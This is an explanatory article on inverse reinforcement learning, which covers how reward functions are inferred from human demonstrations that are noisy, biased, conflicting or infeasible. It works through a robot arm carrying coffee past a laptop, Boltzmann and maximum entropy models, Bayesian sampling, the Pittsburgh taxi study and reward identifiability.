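# Inferring goals from noisy, conflicting or infeasible human demonstrations

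## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and how do demonstrations go wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from how they act. These methods take behaviour, usually recordings of a person doing a task, and produce a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a numerical score for how good it is from that person's point of view. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the problem for an observer who sees optimal behaviour. Real people rarely behave optimally. They make mistakes, act out of habit, disagree with one another, and sometimes physically cannot do what they want, so a learner that assumes their behaviour is optimal may infer goals that nobody has.

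In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

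### The coffee task and its terms

Take a robot arm that has to learn to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop. This is the opening example in *Robots That Know What to Ask* by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026). A person, the demonstrator, steers the arm through the task a few times. The system that observes this, and later has to do the task alone, is the learner. The standard description of such a task has these parts:

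- A state is everything relevant at one moment: where the gripper is, how far the cup leans, where the laptop stands.
- An action is one small movement command.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. With good motors the outcome is nearly certain; with worn ones it is less so.
- The reward is a number for each state.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

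These, together with a distribution over starting states, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the arm got there.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from pick-up to put-down produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory that the learner observes. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest value, given the whole MDP. In the inverse problem, the learner has some demonstrations and the MDP without its reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

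Whether a reward explains a demonstration depends on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. In the simplest model, people do whatever earns the most reward. The Boltzmann model is a popular, less strict alternative in which people choose better trajectories more often than worse ones.

### Features, and what matching them guarantees

Nobody can learn a separate number for every possible position of a robot arm from five demonstrations. Most of the methods in this field therefore describe a state by a handful of features. For their version of the coffee scene, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used four that matter: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the human, and how upright the cup is. The reward is then a weighted sum,

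R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w·φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and w lists the weights. The features are known. The weights are what the person cares about, and the learner has to find them.

For each feature, we can take the discounted sum along a trajectory and average it over the trajectories that a policy produces. These averages are the policy's feature expectations, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the weights come outside the average, and the policy's value is w·μ(π). So two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights.

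Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. Write μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ_L for the learner's, and suppose the distance between them is at most ε. Then, for any weights of length at most 1,

|w·μ_L − w·μ_D| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_L − μ_D‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the gap in reward between learner and demonstrator. The first step holds because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The limit on w loses no generality, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best.

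Suppose we score uprightness and clearance from the laptop between 0 and 1 at each step, with γ = 0.9, so that each can total at most 10. The demonstrator's totals average 9.0 for uprightness and 6.0 for clearance, and the learner's average 8.9 and 6.1. Someone who cares only about uprightness loses 0.1, while someone who cares equally about both loses nothing. The distance between the two pairs of totals is 0.14, so nobody loses more than that, and the learner doesn't need to find out how much the person cares about each.

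To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and repeats. It stops when no weights put the demonstrator ahead of every collected policy by more than ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random with fixed probabilities at the start of each run, then comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations.

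In practice the learner has to estimate μ_D from a limited number of demonstrations. With k features and a permitted failure probability δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the bound does not grow for problems with many states, such as controlling a robot arm. Even so, for four features, γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it comes to roughly 16,000 demonstrations. That is a worst-case figure, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their experiments. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, a few sampled trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator they used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles, and the learned policy reproduced the style every time. They had no true reward to score against,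 so they could judge this only by eye and by comparing feature values.

However, the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standards. If the demonstrator spills coffee, the learner probably will too. Abbeel and Ng also made clear that the weights their algorithm finds need not be the person's true weights.

### Why want the reward itself?

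Even if matching features is enough to do as well as the demonstrator, the weights are useful in practice, mainly because the environment can change. If the laptop moves to the other side of the table, a copied movement may carry the coffee right over the keyboard, while a reward that penalises closeness to the laptop still ranks the available routes correctly. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward remains as good as before. Abbeel and Ng described the whole field of reinforcement learning as resting on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

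This holds only if the reward is right or close enough. Many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere, and two that match on the old table can differ on the new one.

Sometimes people also want to know the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention preference elicitation, where the purpose is to find out what someone values, and Ng and Russell were interested in working out what natural systems optimise. A learner also needs some estimate of the reward if it is to outperform its teacher deliberately. Once it has inferred that the person wanted the cup upright, it can hold the cup straighter than the person did.

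### Why is the cup tilted?

Suppose the cup leans by twenty degrees as the arm passes the laptop. A feature-matching learner will lean the cup too. Whether it should depends on why the demonstrator's cup leaned. The possible reasons are random error, systematic error, conflict and infeasibility.

Some errors are random. The person wanted the cup upright but pushed the joystick up instead of right, a small mistake of the kind that Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, expect from anyone who steers a robot by hand. Such slips go in different directions on different occasions. Averaging can therefore recover the right angle, since twenty degrees left and twenty degrees right average to upright, but it doesn't recover the right feature value. Merker, Walker and Bobu measure uprightness by projecting the gripper's vertical axis onto the true vertical, which gives 1 for an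 upright cup and 0.94 for a lean of twenty degrees to either side. Because slips can only lower that number, a learner that matches the average will aim below what the person wanted, however many demonstrations it collects. The learner needs a model of the errors. If upright trajectories turn up more often than leaning ones, it can then infer a positive weight on uprightness and optimise that, and extra demonstrations will improve the inference.

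Human errors are often messier than this. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes human demonstrations as often having several distinct patterns and irregular noise. In its simulated moon-landing test, standard imitation methods appeared unable to learn from such demonstrations at all, though the result is only suggestive because the test used just three random seeds. Variation in a single feature is also ambiguous. In Merker and colleagues' coffee example, the arm passes the laptop at varying distances, perhaps because the person does not care how close the arm gets to the laptop, or perhaps because keeping the cup level took all their attention.

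With systematic error, the cup leans the same way every time, perhaps because the person learned on a different machine and habitually holds the controls at an angle. A learner that assumes errors are random will infer from this consistency that the person wants the lean, and more demonstrations will make it more confident in that wrong conclusion. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, note that people depart from optimal choice in systematically biased ways. They list risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting among the patterns that researchers have modelled. Hyperbolic discounting is a pull towards immediate rewards that makes people reverse their own plans. Correcting for systematic error requires either a model of the particular bias or evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as asking the person what they meant.

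When demonstrations conflict, there may be no mistake to correct. A second demonstrator has a lid on her cup, doesn't mind if it leans, and wants it delivered quickly. Goals can differ widely even within one task. Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, while their "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged zero in the first demonstration and 0.117 in the second. Pooling the two demonstrations gives the learner a target of about 0.058, a collision rate that suits neither driver. The learner could hit that target exactly by flipping a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive nicely or nastily throughout. One person's demonstrations can also conflict, if she is careful on Monday with a client's laptop on the table and hurried on Tuesday. More data improves the estimate of the mixture but doesn't settle what to do. The learner has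 to keep the goals separate, by person or by occasion, and somebody then has to decide which goal the learner should follow.

Existing work does not always distinguish between experts who differ in skill and experts who have different goals. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), on learning to search for the best among very many arrangements, discusses cases where several imperfect experts label the same state differently. One method it describes filters out unsafe demonstrations and scores the experts. This is sensible if the experts share a goal and differ in skill, but if they have different goals, scoring them means choosing whose goal to follow.

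The last problem, infeasibility, can lie with the demonstrator or the learner. In Jonnavittula and Losey's version of the coffee task, the demonstrator steers a many-jointed arm with a simple joystick, and the best he can do is spill three quarters of the cup. A learner that assumes he could have produced any trajectory, including ones that spill nothing, will infer that he wanted to spill. Treating the spill as noise does not help, because under the Boltzmann model a preference for spilling still explains the demonstration better. The learner needs to change its choice set, the list of what this person could have done. If every other trajectory he can produce spills more, the same demonstration is evidence that he wants the coffee in the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten students using an arm that unavoidably tilted the cup when it moved sideways. As expected, the standard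 method, which assumes that people can demonstrate anything, learned to reproduce what the students had shown, though the sample was small.

A demonstration may be perfect but impossible for the learner to reproduce. For example, a person carrying the cup may turn their wrist in a way that the robot has no joint for. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) lists infeasible motions separately from mistakes and noise, and its method uses the robot's own experience of which movements are possible to reduce the influence of such demonstrations. The learner has no reason here to revise its estimate of what the person wants. It should look for the best route by that standard among the routes it can take. The same problem arises when the demonstrated clearance from both the laptop and the human is more than a narrow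 table allows. Sampling alone can also cause it. Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote that feature expectations estimated from a finite set of demonstrations may be impossible for any policy to achieve.

These faults can overlap. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. This is both a bias of attention and a limit on his options, since he never considered the cheaper packet. For the tilted cup, a habit and a poor joystick both point to the same goal, an upright cup, so a learner that mistakes one for the other does no harm at first. But if someone replaces the joystick, a person with a habit will keep tilting the cup, and a learner that had attributed the tilt to the joystick is likely to infer that it is deliberate.

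## How is a reward inferred when people make random mistakes?

Suppose there are only two routes for carrying the coffee past the laptop, one wide and one close. The only feature that differs between them is total clearance, which is one unit greater on the wide route. A demonstrator who wants to keep the cup away from the laptop steers the arm 100 times. She takes the wide route on 80 trips, but on the other 20 her hand slips and the arm takes the close route.

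A learner that assumes the person always acts optimally will infer the wrong reward from these trips. If clearance had any positive weight, she would never take the close route, and if it had any negative weight, she would never take the wide one. Only a weight of zero makes all 100 trips optimal, so the learner concludes that she doesn't care about the laptop, and it would conclude the same if she had made one mistake instead of twenty.

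### Allowing exceptions at a price

An early repair was to let demonstrations break the rules and charge for it. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, looked for weights that make each demonstrated trajectory beat every alternative by a margin, with a wider margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. For route planning, a natural measure of difference is the number of states that the alternative visits and the teacher did not. In slightly simplified form, the learner solves

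minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·f(ξᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(ξ) + L(ξ, ξᵢ) for every demonstration ξᵢ and every trajectory ξ.

Here f(ξ) is the total of each feature along trajectory ξ, L is the measure of difference, and n is the number of demonstrations. The slack variable ζᵢ is the amount by which demonstration i misses its margin, and C sets the penalty for missing it. The ‖w‖² term keeps the weights small. Without it, the learner could often meet any margin by scaling up all the weights.

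To solve this, the learner adds to its current reward a bonus for departing from the demonstration, then plans the best trajectory under the sum to find the strongest alternative to the demonstration. It shifts the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from those of the alternative, and repeats. The only step that needs much computation is ordinary planning, so any fast planner can be used. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, on maps for outdoor robots. In a part of the map that the learner had not trained on, it planned routes that followed the road after training on example paths that kept to the road, and quite different routes after training on stealthier ones.

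With slack, one mistake no longer rules out the true reward. However, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method has problems when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They expected this to happen often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the learner's description of the world is incomplete.

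For example, a demonstrator might choose among three routes, each with its own feature and each differing from the others by a margin of 1, and take them on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips. Raising the first route's score by a small amount reduces the slack on 40% of trips but increases it by the same amount on the other 60%. No other adjustment helps either, so the program leaves every weight at zero, however many trips it observes, even though the first route is clearly the favourite.

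### The Boltzmann model

The alternative is to say how likely each mistake is. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a trajectory is

P(ξ | w, β) = exp(β w·f(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·f(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimality. If we divide the probability of one trajectory by that of another, the sum cancels:

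P(ξ₁) / P(ξ₂) = exp(β w·(f(ξ₁) − f(ξ₂))).

So only differences in reward matter, and expensive mistakes are exponentially rarer than cheap ones.

In the two-route example, the features differ by one unit, and the demonstrator takes the better route four times as often as the worse one. The best fit therefore has exp(βw) = 4, so βw = ln 4, or about 1.39. The standard error on this estimate is about 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000. With more data, the learner measures more exactly how often random slips happen, and the model converts that frequency into a strength of preference.

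The same formula is still a common starting point for teaching robot arms. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, start with it when describing how robots learn weights for known features. When the features are not given, they train a neural network to score a person's trajectory higher than slightly altered versions of it. This also avoids summing over every possible trajectory.

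### Does she care more, or slip less?

The two-route data determine only the product βw. A weight of 1.39 with β = 1 predicts the wide route on 80% of trips, and so does a weight of 0.69 with β = 2. Both pairs of values give the same probability to any set of demonstrations in any environment, because β and w appear only as a product. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but steers badly from one who cares half as much and steers twice as reliably.

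This is often harmless. A learner that plans with either weight will take the wide route every time, and with several features, doubling all the weights leaves the trade-offs between them unchanged. It matters when the inferred reward is compared with a quantity in fixed units. Suppose the wide route uses extra electricity, and the robot's owner has set the penalty for that at 1 on the same scale. With a clearance weight of 1.39 the wide route is worth taking, and with 0.69 it isn't. Similarly, fitted weights alone can't show whether one person cares more about the laptop than another, because the person with the larger weight may just make fewer random mistakes.

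Most methods fix β by convention. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the weights also reflect the demonstrator's reliability. Researchers could instead measure β on a task where they already know the reward, for example by asking the demonstrator to steer to a marked target and counting the misses. However, she may not be equally reliable on a harder task. Some later methods use a separate β for each demonstrator, or even each feature, and need a further assumption to fix the scale.

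### Keeping many rewards in play

Ramachandran and Amir applied the Boltzmann model to single actions and used it to compute a probability for every candidate reward. Write Q*(s, a; R) for the total discounted reward a person would get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The model is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; R)),

with the sum over the available actions a′. They assume that the person is trying to earn reward rather than exploring, and that her policy stays the same throughout. The probability of a whole set of observed actions is then the product of the individual probabilities. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by a prior, the learner's opinion of each reward before seeing any behaviour, to give the posterior, its opinion afterwards.

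Suppose the demonstrator either likes clearance (w = +1) or dislikes it (w = −1), and the learner initially considers both equally likely. Each wide trip multiplies the odds that the demonstrator likes clearance by exp(β), and each close trip divides them by the same factor. After four wide trips and one close one, the odds are exp(3β) to 1, which is about 20 to 1 if β = 1 and more than three million to 1 if β = 5. A learner that overestimates the demonstrator's reliability, and so sets β too high, will therefore be far too confident after five trips. If the learner instead assumed that the demonstrator was always optimal, the same five trips would rule out both hypotheses.

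The prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, when most states probably have negligible reward. When only a few goal states matter, they suggest a distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range. They also show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of their method. It returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows her whole policy.

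The learner must still choose a policy when it has a distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. It can average the rewards, weighted by their posterior probability, and plan for the average. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, so the policy's expected value across the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward is therefore also the best in expectation.

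Computing that average is the hard part, because nobody can list every reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples them instead:

1. Start from a random reward and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the new reward if it has a higher posterior probability. If it has a lower one, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
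5. Repeat many times, and average the rewards visited.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only about as fast as the square of the number of states. The proof requires every reward to be smaller than some constant divided by the number of states. They call this hardly a restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But it does change the Boltzmann model. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink towards zero, the modelled demonstrator chooses almost at random. Raising β to compensate would restore the model, but the bound on the number of steps would then grow exponentially. So the guarantee covers only demonstrators modelled as very unreliable.

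The method still did well in experiments. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir simulated one demonstrator that had stopped learning before its policy became optimal and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, their method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The second demonstrator's errors were systematic rather than random, so the noise model evidently tolerates some bias, though the experiment was designed to keep that bias mild.

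The main computational burden is planning again for each new candidate reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampling method with much simpler computation at each step. The method can also compute the gradient of the posterior and use it to choose the next sample, instead of moving at random. It scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also works on continuous ones.

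### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived almost the same formula by starting from feature matching instead. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, many mixtures of trajectories match the demonstrated features, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They reasoned that any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the demonstrations.

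Write f̃ for the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), subject to the probabilities summing to one and Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃. If we attach a multiplier η to the first constraint and multipliers w to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero, we get

−log P(ξ) − 1 + w·f(ξ) + η = 0, and so P(ξ) ∝ exp(w·f(ξ)).

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the multipliers are the reward weights. The argument supports the formula as a cautious default for someone who knows only the feature averages, but it is not evidence that human errors follow this pattern.

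To find the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is

ℓ(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ξ)).

Differentiating log Z gives Σ f(ξ) exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z, which is the feature average that the model itself predicts. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ξ | w) f(ξ),

or demonstrated features minus expected features. In the two-route example, with the close route's clearance set to zero, a learner that starts with w = 0 expects the wide route half the time. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight goes up, and it stops rising at 1.39, where the model also predicts 80%. When actions have certain outcomes, the function has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

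The expected features involve a sum over all trajectories, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them:

1. Choose starting weights, and compute f̃ from the demonstrations.
2. Set Z(s) = 1 for every state at the final time step. Working backwards, compute Z(s, a) = exp(w·φ(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) for each action, and add these up over actions to get Z(s).
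3. Set the probability of each action to Z(s, a) / Z(s).
4. Working forwards from the starting state, use these probabilities to compute the chance of being in each state at each step.
5. Add up the chances over time to get the expected number of visits to each state, and multiply by the state's features to get the expected features.
6. Move the weights along the gradient, and go back to step 2 until the expected and demonstrated features agree.

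Once they agree, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and a learner that chooses its actions using the model's probabilities earns as much reward on average as the demonstrator. It also goes too close to the laptop on 20% of trips, as she did. A learner that plans for the highest reward under the fitted weights takes the wide route every time. This is better by her standards if the weight has the right sign.

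### Pittsburgh's taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on what was, to their knowledge, the largest inverse reinforcement learning problem yet. Over 12 weeks they recorded 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 road segments as states, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their origins and destinations.

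| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model on single actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy performed best, by a statistically significant margin. But the action-by-action Boltzmann model achieved most of the same improvement over the fastest-route rule, so modelling error at all mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers had also dropped about 30% of the recorded trips for being too short, too roundabout or too noisy, which removed some of the worst behaviour before the test began. Because the drivers' true weights were unknown, the test shows that the model predicts routes well, but not whether it found what the drivers cared about.

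The models in the last two rows of the table divide probability differently. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two places, where path 3 splits off at the first junction and paths 1 and 2 divide later. The action model gives each option at the first junction half the probability, so path 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third. The action model's figures also change on the return journey, because the junctions come in a different order, even though reversing the trip is no reason for a driver's preferences to change. But if paths 1 and 2 are two lanes of the same street, a driver might well treat them as one option, and then 50% is the better prediction for path 3.

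Some apparent mistakes in the taxi data were probably not mistakes. The drivers may have been avoiding a traffic jam, for example. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a person may act on information the learner doesn't have. They report that a model extended to include the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion predicted 82.6% of the average route, and at least 90% of the route on 61.0% of trips.

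### When outcomes are partly luck

The taxi model assumes that a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. If outcomes are random, a trajectory depends on chance as well as the person's choices. The 2008 method handles this only approximately, by multiplying exp(w·f(ξ)) by the probability of the random outcomes along the way. This approximation is reasonable if randomness has little effect on behaviour.

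When randomness does affect the outcome, the approximation treats good luck as something the person can choose. Suppose worn motors make the close route unreliable, so that half the time the arm gets through quickly, for a total reward of 2, and half the time it hits the laptop, for −2. The wide route always earns 1. The close route earns 0 on average, so a sensible person mostly goes wide. But the approximation scores the close route by averaging the exponentials, ½(e² + e⁻²) ≈ 3.76, against e¹ ≈ 2.72 for the wide one, and predicts that she will take the close route 58% of the time. Even if hitting the laptop were infinitely bad, the close route would still score ½e² ≈ 3.69, and the predicted share of wide trips could never exceed 42%. A learner that observes her going wide on 73% of trips therefore cannot explain this by her dislike of hitting the laptop.

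The solution is to average over luck before taking the exponential. The close route then scores e⁰ = 1, and the model predicts the wide route 73% of the time. In general the learner computes, working backwards from the end of the task,

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions,

and the probability of action a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gave the general theory. They maximise causal entropy, which measures the spread of each choice given only what has happened so far, so the model cannot let a person's action depend on luck that is still to come. With certain outcomes, the result is the same as in the 2008 method.

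### Accidents and bad sensors

All of these methods assume that small mistakes are common and that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. Real accidents often don't follow this pattern. Suppose that after the original 100 trips, the demonstrator's sleeve catches the joystick once, and the arm takes a path with ten units less clearance than the alternative. At a weight of 1.39 (with β = 1), the Boltzmann model gives this a probability of about one in a million. A lower weight makes the accident less improbable, and the best fit over all 101 trips is 0.85, so one accident has reduced her apparent concern for the laptop by more than a third. If accidents keep happening at the same rate, more data will only make the learner more certain of 0.85.

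Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, argued that most earlier methods trusted all of a demonstrator's behaviour equally. They gave each observed action a hidden variable for its reliability, with a Laplace prior, which suits errors that are rare but may be large. Their learner alternates between estimating which actions are unreliable given the current reward and re-estimating the reward with those actions discounted. They report significantly more accurate learning than with previous approaches, both on synthetic data and on real vehicle routes with noticeable errors.

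A much cruder model shows why this works. Suppose that on 1% of trips, whatever the stakes, the person's choice is effectively a coin toss. The sleeve accident then has a probability of at least 0.5% under any weight. The learner no longer needs to lower the weight to explain the accident, and the estimate returns to about 1.4. At that weight, the odds are more than 5,000 to 1 that the trip was an accident.

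This method can treat a rare but deliberate action as a mistake. A taxi driver who makes one long detour to a hospital looks much like one who missed a turn. If the learner discards that trip, it loses its only evidence that some things matter more to the driver than time. The method is safest when there is reason to think the learner's features cover everything the person cares about.

The observer may also make mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator still takes the wide route 80% of the time, but a faulty camera records the wrong route on one trip in ten. It will record the wide route on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of trips, and the learner will infer a weight of 1.05 instead of 1.39. Recording more trips won't correct the weight, because the recorded share will stay near 74%. Averaging removes the errors that the model already allows for, but anything else that happens at a steady rate, whether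 accidents, misreadings or a systematic bias in the person, will distort the inferred weight.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, studied an extreme case, in which a robot has to slip past a patrolling robot that it can mostly hear but not see. Sound gets weaker with distance, so loudness indicates where the patroller is, and a change in loudness indicates which way it is moving. The learner has an observation model, which gives the probability of each sound for each state and action. It treats the true trajectory as hidden and repeats two steps:

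1. Using the current reward, work out how probable each possible trajectory is, given the sounds, the patroller's likely choices and the ways it can physically move. Average the features over these trajectories.
2. Fit maximum entropy weights to those averages as if they came from ordinary demonstrations.

The simpler alternative is to pick the most likely state and action for each sound separately and treat the result as a clean demonstration, but the resulting path can jump from one end of the corridor to the other. The full method considers whole trajectories, which rules out such jumps, and in simulation its advantage grew as the noise increased. Shahryari and Doshi scored the methods by how much value the learned policy lost under the patroller's true reward. Arora and Doshi recommend this measure because two rewards can differ in scale and still lead to identical behaviour.

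With real robots and 30 minutes per run, the full method got past the patroller in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the simpler alternative and 1 for attacking at a random moment. This is fairly convincing evidence that the full method beats random attack, but not that it beats the simpler alternative, since chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs in either direction over a third of the time.

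The learner also uses its current guess about the reward to interpret unclear sounds, then updates the guess from that interpretation, so a bad first guess can lead to a poor final answer. The method also needs an accurate observation model, which usually means testing the sensor separately. Using the camera's correct error rate of one trip in ten, the learner can work back from the observed 74% to the true 80%, and so to an estimate of 1.39. If it assumes a rate of one in twenty, it will settle on 1.19, however many trips it watches.

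## How much of the reward do demonstrations determine?

Unlimited demonstrations, free of mistakes and recording errors, would show exactly what the demonstrator does in every state. They still wouldn't determine her reward, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The feasible reward set contains all rewards consistent with the demonstrations under a stated assumption about the demonstrator.

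Ng and Russell described this set for an optimal demonstrator in a problem with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state. Write P_d for the matrix of transition probabilities when she takes her usual action in each state, and P_a for the matrix when she takes action a instead. A reward R fits if and only if

(P_d − P_a)(I − γP_d)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a, where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_d)⁻¹R lists the value of each state if she carries on as usual. It comes from rearranging V = R + γP_dV, which defines value as the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. So the condition is that her usual action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

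A constant reward always satisfies the inequality. If every state earns 1 and γ = 0.9, every state has a value of 10. Each row of P_d and P_a sums to 1, so both actions lead to an average value of 10, and the left side is zero. All behaviour is equally good under this reward, so the demonstrated behaviour is optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that another family of rewards always fits if the reward can depend on the action. These rewards give a positive amount of any size for the demonstrated action in each state and nothing for the others. Such a reward explains the coffee demonstrations by assuming that the person wanted to make exactly those movements, so it is useless once the laptop moves. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one that separates the demonstrated policy most widely from the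 alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the other rewards in the set fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Rewards that cancel out

Some of the remaining rewards are very different from the true one. Suppose the arm goes from the pick-up point to either the wide side or the close side of the laptop, and then to the put-down point, where the task ends. The true reward is 1 for the move from the wide side to the put-down point and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9, the wide route has a return of 0.9 and the close route has a return of 0.

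We can now add a bonus of 4.5 for moving to the close side and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The close route is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. A person with this reward would love approaching the laptop and hate moving away from it, but she would behave just like someone who only wants to keep clear of it.

This is called potential shaping. Give each state s a number Υ(s), its potential, and add γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the example, the close side has a potential of 5 and all the other states have 0. Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

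Σ γᵗ[γΥ(sₜ₊₁) − Υ(sₜ)] = −Υ(s₀),

because each positive term cancels the next negative one. The total depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and never changes which policy is best.

### Noisy people reveal more

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are indistinguishable under three behavioural models. If the demonstrator is optimal, two rewards are indistinguishable exactly when they have the same optimal actions in every state. For example, if she has three options and always takes the first, rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both fit, so the learner cannot tell which option is second best.

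Skalse and Abate assume here that an optimal person sometimes takes each of the optimal actions. This assumption rules out a constant reward unless she takes every available action in every state. If she instead always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the learner can't even tell which policies are optimal.

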